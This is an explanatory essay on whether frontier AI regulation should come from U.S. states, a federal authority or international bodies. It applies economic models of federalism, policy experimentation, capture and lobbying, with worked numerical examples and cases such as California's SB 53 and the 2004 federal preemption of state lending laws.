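An agreement changes incentives if each country acts because the others do. For weaker-link goods, *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design agreements that benefit them all and that none has reason to break. Prompt incident reporting might work this way, since a country that hid its incidents could lose access to everyone else's reports. Promises to hold back a profitable model are harder to sustain, because a country that secretly broke one would gain an advantage over its rivals.

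The G20 includes both the United States and China, where the leading developers are, but it works by consensus, so either country could block a demanding text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

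A coalition of that kind would help least with the risks that most need an agreement. The countries that joined would mostly be those that were already careful, like the two at 0.99 in the example, so the joint chance of avoiding disaster would hardly rise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with reluctant countries by restricting trade in those chemicals with non-members and later by paying poorer members' costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would make careful testing cheaper for governments that lack their own specialists. The offer would do much less to persuade a country that has the specialists but does not want to slow its developers down.

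## What can be learned from different rules in different places

A federal floor or an international agreement needs specific rules, and nobody yet knows which rules make AI safer at a reasonable cost. Yearly audits, for example, might catch dangerous flaws or merely produce paperwork. If several states try different rules, every state can see the results. Oates discussed this idea as "laboratory federalism" in his 1999 survey. It goes back to Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

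Trying several rules at once saves time. If five untested audit methods each have a one-in-three chance of working, a government that tests one every two years could need ten years to test them all. Five states, each testing a different method, could finish in two years, with an 87% chance that at least one works.

### Why states wait for each other

The results of a policy trial are a spillover. Ohio's legislators can learn from Colorado's experience without running a trial themselves, so they have a reason to let Colorado go first. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, showed how this makes politicians seeking reelection less willing to try new policies. A governor who wants higher office might be more willing, since they need achievements to point to.

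Suppose two identical states are each considering a new rule. A trial costs a state $25 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. A successful rule is worth $100 million to each state that uses it, and copying it is free.

- If its neighbour does nothing, a state expects to gain $33 million from a trial, which is more than the cost.
- If its neighbour is already running a trial, a second one helps only when the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds. The chance of that is 2/9, so the expected gain is $22 million, and the state prefers to wait.

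Two trials would give the states a combined net gain of $61 million, compared with $42 million from one. The problem grows with the number of states. With fifty states, the total gain would be highest if eleven ran trials, but once one state has started a trial, no other state has a reason to run one too.

A central government might be the better experimenter because it counts the benefit to everyone. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, worked out when this is true. In his model, governments choose between a familiar policy and an untested one, then choose again after seeing the results. The central government must use the same policy everywhere.

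The central government experiments more when regions are alike, because a policy that works in one will probably work in the others. Similarity also makes local governments more inclined to wait for each other's results. Adding regions strengthens both effects. Local governments may experiment more than a central one when regions differ, because a neighbour's results are then a poor guide. They may also do so when there are several new policies to test, because a state can learn more by trying one its neighbour has not tried.

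The fifty states face the same few frontier AI models, which favours having a central authority run the experiments. However, there are many untested ways to regulate those models, and that is a reason to let the states experiment.

Strumpf's result also depends on the uniformity assumption. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) raises the same objection as Breton, that central governments can vary their policies by region. China's central government has done so for decades.

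### A contest to write the national rule

States also choose what kind of rule to try. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, found that states left alone choose rules that are too different from one another. Their model has three steps:

1. Each state picks a version of the rule, which may be closer to its own tastes or to its neighbour's.
2. Each state decides whether to pay for a trial.
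3. After seeing the results, each state keeps its own version or copies its neighbour's.

Ideally, both states would choose versions near the middle, so that either could use the other's success. But a version that the neighbour likes gives the neighbour a reason to wait. Each state therefore picks a version its neighbour would dislike, even though it likes that version less itself, to force the neighbour to run its own trial.

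A central government can reduce this problem by promising to impose one version on both states after the trials. If only one trial succeeds, the government adopts that version. Otherwise it adopts whichever version the typical national voter prefers. A state that doesn't run a trial may then have to adopt its neighbour's rule, even one that failed. That gives it a stronger reason to run its own trial, so its neighbour has less need to choose an unattractive version.

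The table uses the costs and odds from the earlier example, which match an illustration in the 2013 version of the study. The states now want rules 30 points apart on a scale of strictness. A rule 10 points from a state's ideal costs it $1 million, and one 30 points away costs $9 million.

| Arrangement | Gap between the two versions tried | Expected net gain per state |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 17 points | $29 million |
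| States left alone | 83 points | $18 million |
| One version imposed after the trials | 56 points | $21 million |

Callander and Harstad show that this argument for starting with many rules and consolidating later holds only under narrow conditions. In this example, the advantage disappears once the states' tastes are more than about 35 points apart. With two states, each trial must also be more likely to fail than to succeed. If success is likely, a state expects its neighbour to find a good rule and knows the central government may discard the state's own rule. The condition becomes stricter with more states. With fifty competing states, consolidation could help only if each trial had less than a 2% chance of success.

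Consolidation looks better if having one rule is valuable in itself, as developers who complain about a patchwork of rules say it is. But payments could also encourage states to run trials, without a central rule. If the two states in the first example were identical and a state that copied the other's successful rule had to pay it about $8 million, both would run trials. Federal grants for well-evaluated state trials would have a similar effect.

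The promise of consolidation also motivates states only if they expect the national rule to come from a successful state. The House's 2025 moratorium offered no such incentive, because it would have barred state rules without adopting any of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer, since it built on the same kinds of duties as the state laws. But California's law was less than seven months old when the sponsors introduced that version, so Congress would have ended the competition among the states before seeing many results.

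Consolidation need not be permanent. Callander and Harstad suggest that a central government will return a subject to the states when circumstances change and it needs new ideas, as Congress did with welfare in the 1990s. AI changes faster than welfare policy, so Congress could need to return AI regulation to the states within a few years of adopting a national rule that suited the models of 2026.

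### Whether governments learn from each other

States copy each other's laws, sometimes without studying them. Strumpf recounts that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typing errors.

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced 602 policies across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had. States may have been learning from their neighbours, but competition between them or similar local needs could also explain this. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been whether the same party controls the state and the earlier adopters. This partisan pattern remained after DellaVigna and Kim adjusted for voters' opinions and for migration between states, and it held both for policies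 that research had found effective and for those it had not.

The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is the clearest example. From 2014 the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90%. Democratic states mostly accepted and many Republican ones held out, although Republican states had a larger share of residents who would benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, how a state voted did not predict when it joined.

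These patterns don't prove that party control caused each decision, but they weaken the case for laboratory federalism, because a successful trial is much less useful if half the states ignore it. The three states with frontier AI laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Three states are too few to establish a pattern, but a good result in California may not persuade Texas to adopt a similar law.

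A central government that organises the trials can also learn the wrong lessons. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied how Chinese ministries test policies in selected places before deciding whether to apply them nationwide. In the working-paper version, Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 trials between 1980 and 2020. They found three sources of error:

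- More than 80% of the trials took place in areas that were better off than the rest. Officials' career incentives and connections explained nearly half of this bias.
- Local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, and that extra money was missing when the policy went national.
- The central government did not fully allow for either problem. If a trial area happened to receive a windfall from land sales, the policy was more likely to become national, although the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked.

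After a policy launched nationally, places that resembled the trial areas benefited most. American states that introduce new policies are much less unusual than those trial areas were. DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that richer or more capable states were more likely to go first. California, however, is an unusual place to test AI rules because many leading developers have offices there. A law that works when officials can meet a company's safety staff across town may work less well for a small agency in another state.

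### What state AI laws have taught so far

Colorado's 2024 act could have shown whether a legal duty to avoid discrimination changes how companies use AI, whether it reduces discrimination, and what it costs, but legislators replaced the act before it took effect. They had spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

Other states did learn from the episode that a narrower law could pass with support from both parties after legislators failed to agree on how to make a broad duty workable. The replacement drops most of the required risk assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software influences an important decision, explain a bad outcome, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Evidence on whether the new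 approach works can come only after January 2027, and xAI's lawsuit could delay it further.

New York gave up the chance to test yearly audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases when it aligned its frontier AI law with California's. California's bill had already lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Illinois is following the same approach, so three states are testing nearly the same rules, and the stronger options remain untested.

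Callander and Harstad's basic model predicts instead that the policies of states left alone will diverge. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the model doesn't include regulated companies. Developers prefer similar laws and lobby for them in every capital.

Other states can learn little so far from the incident reports that developers file under SB 53. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies. California must begin publishing yearly summaries, with names removed, by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Secrecy is reasonable because attackers could learn from a report how to misuse a model, but without company names it will be hard to tell whose precautions failed.

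California is already planning changes. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an order of 18 September 2026 in which Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside checks, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The state released its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials may be drawing on incident reports that outsiders cannot see, but they have no other state's results to compare because no state has tried these measures.

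Chen (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. This is modest evidence that the company can tolerate SB 53, although a company may also ask for stronger rules because they would bind its competitors.

### Laws that leave no state to compare

Researchers usually judge a state law by comparing the change in that state with the change in a similar state without the law. DellaVigna and Kim found that 170 papers from between 2012 and 2021 in a leading series of economics working papers used differences between state policies.

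Colorado's new law on automated decisions could suit this method. For example, the share of rejected older applicants who later get an interview might rise from 4% to 7% in Colorado and from 4% to 5% in Utah. If the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states, the law would have added two percentage points.

Comparing states makes a law's benefits harder to detect the more they spread to other states, and the method fails when a law changes a product nationwide. If a developer responds to California's SB 53 by testing its model more carefully, people in Ohio get the safer model too. Serious incidents might fall from 12 to 8 a year in both states. The comparison would then show no effect, whether or not the law caused the decline.

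Researchers could compare developers instead. SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from companies above its revenue threshold, so companies just below it could serve as a comparison. But very few companies are that close to the threshold, and smaller companies differ in other ways. A regulator could learn more by randomly assigning different testing methods to successive models. Only an authority with power over several developers could arrange this, and even then results would come slowly because there are only a handful of developers.

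Comparisons work better for rules on how people use AI:

| Subject | What researchers could compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Test scores and cheating in districts with and without limits on chatbots | Pupils can use chatbots at home |
| Hiring | Interview rates for different groups of applicants | Software suppliers may change the product in every state |
| Police use of facial recognition | Solved crimes and wrongful arrests | Cities that restrict it may already police differently |

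AI rules already differ between some places. A study of AI policy in German states by Jobin, Güttel and colleagues (2021) points to American examples such as Massachusetts's limits on government use of facial recognition and separate legislation in San Francisco. But places that choose such rules differ from places that don't, and the growing influence of political party widens the difference, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of the rules. A state could avoid much of this problem by choosing at random which school districts start a new rule first and comparing them with the districts that start later.

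### Trials that cannot be undone

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that AI rules should come from many legislatures working in parallel. Independent legislatures have independent ideas, he writes, and AI is too large and fast-moving a subject for any single body. He adds that Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so waiting for Congress to regulate AI could mean having no rules at all. He has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation.

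His argument is strong for hiring and schools, where states can pursue different ideas and compare the results. It is weaker for frontier developers, because the states that have acted so far have mostly pursued the same idea.

Brandeis assumed that a state could experiment without endangering the others and could stop if the experiment went badly. Suppose a state loosens its rules on testing AI models, and there is a one in three chance that the old rules were useless. If they were, the change saves $1 billion a year for 20 years. Otherwise, it causes $3 billion of damage a year for as long as the looser rules last.

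Permanently loosening the rules would lose $33 billion on average, while a one-year trial, followed by repeal if damage appears, would gain nearly $5 billion. But if the whole $60 billion of damage came in the first year, perhaps because a thief had copied a dangerous model, repeal would come too late and the trial would be as bad a choice as the permanent change. People in other states would bear much of the loss.

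The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to avoid experiments with weak rules, but not a good reason to avoid experiments with strict ones, which usually lead to expense or delay. It also does not always favour a single authority, because if a national rule is too weak, no state will have a stricter one to limit the damage. Jobin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Chad Squitieri's point that a wrong rule is easier to reverse in one state than in a whole country.

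Weinberg largely accepts the objection. He wants Congress to set minimum requirements for existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and to let states go further. States could then try out audits, release standards or liability rules beyond the federal minimum, and repeal the ones that failed.

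## How a single authority behaves in practice

A federal minimum helps only if Congress sets a sensible one. Oates mostly takes that for granted. In his theory, local governments ignore the effects of their choices on outsiders, as real ones often do, but the central government weighs everyone's interests and fails only by treating every district alike. Real national politicians answer to particular districts, parties and donors, so a fair comparison has to include political failures at both levels.

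### A legislature with districts to serve

*Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) replaces the well-meaning centre with a legislature of one representative from each of two districts. The legislature can give the districts different levels of a public good, so the uniformity assumption no longer applies. But everyone pays the same tax, so each district bears only half the cost of the public good it receives.

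In one version of the model, a narrow majority controls the legislature. With two districts, this means that one representative, picked at random, decides for both. If people in that representative's district have an average taste of m, the choice is

2m(1 − κ)/p at home and 2mκ/p in the other district

The 2 appears because the other district pays half the bill. Suppose again that p is 1, the districts' tastes are 1 and 3, and κ is 0.2. The ideal levels are 1.4 and 2.6. If district 2's representative is in charge, district 2 gets 4.8 and district 1 gets 1.2. If district 1's representative is in charge, district 1 gets 1.6, and district 2, whose people care three times as much, gets 0.4. Average surplus is −2.70, compared with −1.24 under local choice. LSE's *Lecture 7*, a set of notes on the model, names the two problems as uncertainty, since no district knows what it will get, and misallocation,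 since spending favours whoever holds power.

In the other version, the two representatives cooperate and choose the levels that are best for them jointly. This would be ideal if each representative had the tastes of a typical voter at home, but voters anticipate the bargain. With no spillovers, a district gains by electing someone who cares twice as much as its own people do, because it gets a higher level and its neighbour pays half the cost. Both districts do this and end up with levels of 2 and 6 instead of 1 and 3.

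With spillovers, the representatives' tastes can diverge. At κ = 0.2, district 2 elects someone with a taste of about 5.8. That pushes spending far above what district 1 wants, so district 1 elects someone with a taste of about 0.17 to resist. The levels are then 1.3 and 4.7, and surplus is −1.61.

The table shows how large the spillover must be before each kind of centre does better than local choice.

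| Kind of centre | Identical districts | Tastes of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning, with one level for all | Any κ above 0 | κ above 0.20 |
| Cooperative legislature | κ above 0.24 | κ above 0.31 |
| Legislature run by a narrow majority | κ above 0.32 | κ above 0.38 |

Oates's trade-off still holds, but spillovers must be larger than in his model before a single authority does better than separate ones. Even identical districts can be better off with separate authorities, which could not happen in Oates's model.

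Lockwood (2005), in *Fiscal Decentralization*, points out that Besley and Coate assume legislators cooperate, without deriving this from rules for proposing and voting on policies. National taxes seldom differ by district, but if they did and legislators could use them to compensate each other, voters would have no reason to elect extreme representatives, and the centre would reach the ideal outcome.

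In Lockwood's model, the legislature chooses cheap projects over valuable ones. Suppose three states each want a federally funded AI research centre, and all three split the cost of whatever Congress approves. Two of the centres would cost $110 million and $120 million and be worth $100 million each to their home states. The third would cost $130 million and be worth $200 million. The first two states vote for each other's centres because each receives $100 million of benefit for about $77 million in tax. Congress therefore approves two centres with a combined net loss of $30 million and rejects one with a net gain of $70 million. A state choosing a partner considers the cost of the partner's project, which it will help pay, but not the project's value.

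A majority can steer federal AI money to its own states. It has less room to favor them through safety rules for frontier models, because it can't give them a safer version of the same model, but it can change the level for everyone. At κ = 0.5, a narrow majority sets a common level of 1 when district 1 is in power and 3 when district 2 is. Average surplus is then −1.80, compared with −2.58 under separate local rules, −1.61 when developers follow the strictest state everywhere, and −1.23 under a steady common level of 2. Such swings could plausibly happen. The House voted in 2025 to suspend state AI laws, and by December 2026 members of Congress were proposing to let the government block dangerous models.

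### Competition as a restraint on government

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modelled government as a "Leviathan" that raises as much revenue as it can. They recommended dividing the power to tax among many governments so that people and businesses could leave those that taxed too much. On this view, competition can push selfish governments' taxes down to about the right level, even though it makes well-meaning governments tax too little. Lockwood describes research finding that agreements between governments to stop competing help voters only if officials care little about enriching themselves.

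LSE compares such agreements with agreements between companies. Companies that share a factory may save money, but they may also use the arrangement to fix prices. Governments that consolidate to save money or deal with spillovers likewise remove the threat that their residents could get a better deal in a neighboring jurisdiction.

Janeba and Wilson (2010), in *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition*, model a central government controlled by a narrow majority and regions that compete for capital. In their main model, it is never best to give the centre every task. A region that provides only a few services needs only a small tax on capital, so it has little fear of losing capital and provides those services almost efficiently. When regions can also top up what the centre provides, giving the centre every task is sometimes best, but only if the ruling majority has little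 power to favour its own regions.

In AI policy, competition between states discourages them from overtaxing data centres but does little to stop them from misusing market-access rules. Dividing authority can even make abuse more likely, because if fifty governments could each block a model's release, a developer would need to stay on good terms with all of them.

Voters can also compare governments without anyone moving, which economists call yardstick competition. If New York's officials act on incident reports within a week and California's take six months, Californians can ask why. If a single federal office handled all the reports, they would have no other office to compare it with. LSE reports American evidence that voters respond to results in neighbouring states.

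Evidence is mixed on whether competing governments are more honest. In Lockwood's survey, one study finds less corruption in countries where local governments do more of the spending, while another finds more corruption in federal countries. Research within the United States and Indonesia suggests that local spending reduces corruption only if local governments can also raise their own money. Otherwise, officials look for other sources of income. A state required to oversee AI without a budget for it would be similarly tempted to rely on the companies it oversees.

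### Whether a centre answers to any one place

In *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, Seabright (1996) defined the loss of accountability under centralisation as a fall in the chance that a given region's welfare decides whether the government is re-elected.

Suppose there are three states. A politician who serves a state well has a 60% chance of winning it, and one who neglects it is certain to lose it. Serving the state well therefore raises a governor's chance of re-election by 60 percentage points. A president needs to win two of the three states. For a president who already serves two of them well, serving the third raises the chance of re-election from 36% to about 65%. The gain is only 29 points because the third state changes the result only if the president wins exactly one of the other two.

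Seabright also recognised that a central office is worth more to its holder, which works in the other direction. If the presidency were worth three times as much as a governorship, the president's 29 points would outweigh the governor's 60. But Lockwood's work with Jean Hindriks counts against the centre, because a national politician can serve a bare majority of regions well and exploit the rest.

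*A Principal-Agent Building Block for the Study of Decentralization and Integration* (Tommasi and Weinschelbaum, 1999) derives the same trade-off without assuming differences in taste. Every citizen would like someone else to keep officials honest, and the more citizens share a government, the harder it is for them to control it. Tommasi and Weinschelbaum weigh this weaker control against the centre's advantage in dealing with spillovers.

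States can also check the central government by passing laws that their senators then defend. Domenic Powell, in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise on the 2025 moratorium partly to protect an existing Tennessee law against using AI to copy artists' voices and likenesses.

### Which level is easier to capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees or another special interest instead of the public. James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers* that small governments are easier for one faction to control. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) tests that argument with a model in which lobbies fund campaigns that sway poorly informed voters.

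In the model, the national government is harder to capture than local ones, as Madison argued, if voters know more about national politics than local politics or if rich interests are less well organised nationally. If neither is true, the national government can be easier to capture. Local swings partly cancel out across a country, so a lobby can predict the national winner more reliably. For example, a party with a 60% chance in each of nine independent districts has about a 73% chance of winning most of them, which makes it safer for a lobby to back. Bardhan and Mookherjee (1999) add that moving power to local governments increases capture where local inequality is high and reduces it where inequality is low. Coalition governments limit capture at the national level.

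They concluded that only evidence could settle the matter. Mookherjee (2015) was still calling for research on a wider range of political failures than capture and corruption. For AI, the conditions are mixed. The national press covers federal AI policy far more closely than it covers most state legislatures' work on AI, which favours the centre. But the main developers are few and already organised nationally, so the centre lacks the protection it has when rich interests are scattered.

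### When Washington freed national banks from state law

A federal decision about mortgages is one of the best tests of what preemption does. From 1999, a number of states passed laws against predatory lending practices, such as penalties for repaying early, large final payments, and loans made without checking whether the borrower could afford them. In early 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, ruled that state laws on the terms of credit did not apply to those banks. The OCC argued that complying with many different laws was costly, especially for smaller banks that operated in several states.

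The ruling freed national banks, but not other lenders, from state antipredatory lending laws, so it mattered only in states where those laws were strict. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) uses both differences to estimate the ruling's effect. Suppose that defaults on national banks' loans rose by 6 percentage points in strict states and 3 elsewhere, while defaults on other lenders' loans rose by 4 and 3. The extra rise in strict states would be 3 points for national banks and 1 point for other lenders, so the estimated effect of preemption would be 2 points. This comparison removes anything that affected all lenders in a state, such as falling house prices, and anything that affected national banks everywhere.

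The study found that preemption led to riskier lending and more foreclosures. Roberto Quercia, quoted in National Mortgage Professional, said that state consumer laws had worked and that lenders with "a regulatory free pass" took advantage of it.

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, national banks' share of subprime lending (lending to riskier borrowers) rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in the states where they had previously faced strict laws, according to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group. That was the largest rise anywhere, but some of it may have come from rivals going out of business, as many subprime lenders did in 2007. The group also reports that foreclosure rates in June 2008 were 12% higher in states without predatory-lending laws, but *The Preemption Effect* (2010), the report version of the main study, notes that the earlier work did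 not adjust for other differences between states.

Preemption also had defenders after the crisis. *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption*, a law article, argues that making national banks comply with fifty sets of laws would cost far more than it gained. Some borrowers defaulted, but easier credit also let others buy homes and keep them. Many of the worst lenders were never national banks, so preemption cannot explain most of the crisis.

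The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)'s override of state consumer laws shows how a central regulator can remove a protection without replacing it. Lisa Madigan, then attorney general of Illinois, later told investigators that the OCC had been "zealous" in blocking the states and "lax" in protecting consumers. In 2010, Congress limited the agency's power to override these laws. It also provided that a state law would not conflict with the new federal protections merely because it protected consumers more.

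The comparison with AI is imperfect because the OCC depended on fees from national banks. Those banks could switch to state charters, which gave the agency a reason to regulate them leniently. A regulator that every AI developer had to obey would not face that pressure, though it would still face lobbying.

### One place to lobby

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on both federal and state politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that favors one national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta created separate groups for state elections and planned to spend about $65 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports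 candidates who want AI safeguards.

Meta reported spending more than $20 million on directly lobbying the federal government in 2025, on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending a few million each. Meta's state spending suggests that having many legislatures does not keep money out of AI policy. The money also comes from companies that disagree with each other.

Consolidation reduces the number of contests the industry has to win to avoid a strict rule. Suppose five large states each consider such a rule, and the industry has an 80% chance of defeating it in each. If developers would follow one state's strict rule everywhere, supporters of strict rules need to win in only one state, while the industry has to win in all five and has a 33% chance of doing so. With a single authority, the industry has to win only once and has an 80% chance of doing so. Having many jurisdictions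 therefore makes a strict rule more likely, which is good if a single authority would be too weak but harmful if the strict rule is a bad one.

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argued that under a ban on state laws, companies could still lobby Washington while state representatives could do nothing for their own voters. Congress had passed almost nothing on AI, so the ban would have left almost no AI-specific regulation. They also doubted that a patchwork of state laws would be too hard to follow, because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with local rules and AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe.

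A single authority also has no second regulator to catch its mistakes. Suppose a regulator misses one dangerous model in ten. If a second regulator makes independent mistakes at the same rate, both miss only one in a hundred. But if half of each regulator's misses come from evidence that neither could have seen, both miss about one in twenty, so the second regulator helps only modestly. Adding it also blocks more safe models. If each regulator wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, independently of the other, and either can stop a release, together they block 19% of safe models.

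### What only a large authority can do

The best reply to these criticisms is that small authorities, even honest ones, may be unable to do the job. Evidence that a foreign government is trying to steal a model usually comes from intelligence agencies, and few state officials are allowed to see it. Developers also have good reason to show their secrets to one secure laboratory instead of fifty.

A national authority can act faster when a danger is national. It could halt a model everywhere with one order, while a state might spend weeks persuading a court that its law applies to a company based elsewhere. A national authority is also harder to intimidate, because hardly any developer could afford to abandon the whole American market. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. California could raise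 the penalty, but a small state that did so would risk losing the product.

States can make up part of the difference by working together. Powell describes how state banking supervisors examine companies jointly and share data, and how attorneys general often sue as a group. Neither arrangement gives states classified information.

Secrecy, however, makes a central regulator harder to judge. If officials allow a model to go ahead based on classified evidence, voters cannot tell whether the decision was sound or a favour. In 2004 the OCC already had the staff, access and legal power to protect borrowers, but it lacked the will to use them.

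### One authority for the world

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) was the first paper to set out in full the trade-offs of a single international body for AI. It draws on the history of treaties on trade, the environment and weapons.

Central bodies have more political power than scattered ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might clash with its rules. Environmental policy has no central body, and fixing one problem can worsen another. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with others that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to run, and it is easier for poor countries and charities to take part in because they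 can't send experts to dozens of separate meetings.

Central bodies, however, are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 participants and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Central bodies can also be brittle once built. Whoever captures one gains control of everything it governs, and a weak one can prevent a better arrangement, an outcome that Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They add that many separate bodies can also be captured, because powerful countries and companies have the resources to attend every meeting.

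Countries setting up a single authority also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal duties light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States has since left twice. The choice is especially difficult for AI because a country with lax rules outside the agreement can undo much of what the members achieve.

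Governments can move negotiations to the forum that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO. Campaigners can do the same for good ends, as when they left a stalled forum and won a treaty against landmines. Cihon and colleagues saw the talks on autonomous weapons as a candidate for a similar move. In November 2026, after 13 years, governments in those talks agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding.

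Other events have supported both sides. The WTO, the main example of a strong central body, lost its ability to hear appeals in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, a kind of brittleness the authors underrated. But separate bodies have sometimes merged voluntarily. France and Canada's plan for an international AI panel, which the United States had opposed in the G7, became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and joined with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2024.

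Later proposals mostly avoid choosing between one body and many. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested that separate institutions could build scientific consensus, set standards, widen access to AI and carry out safety research. That year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and members would refuse AI products from countries that failed inspection. The central body would then need only a small staff and a narrow mandate, but the threat of refusing products would be effective only if the largest markets joined.
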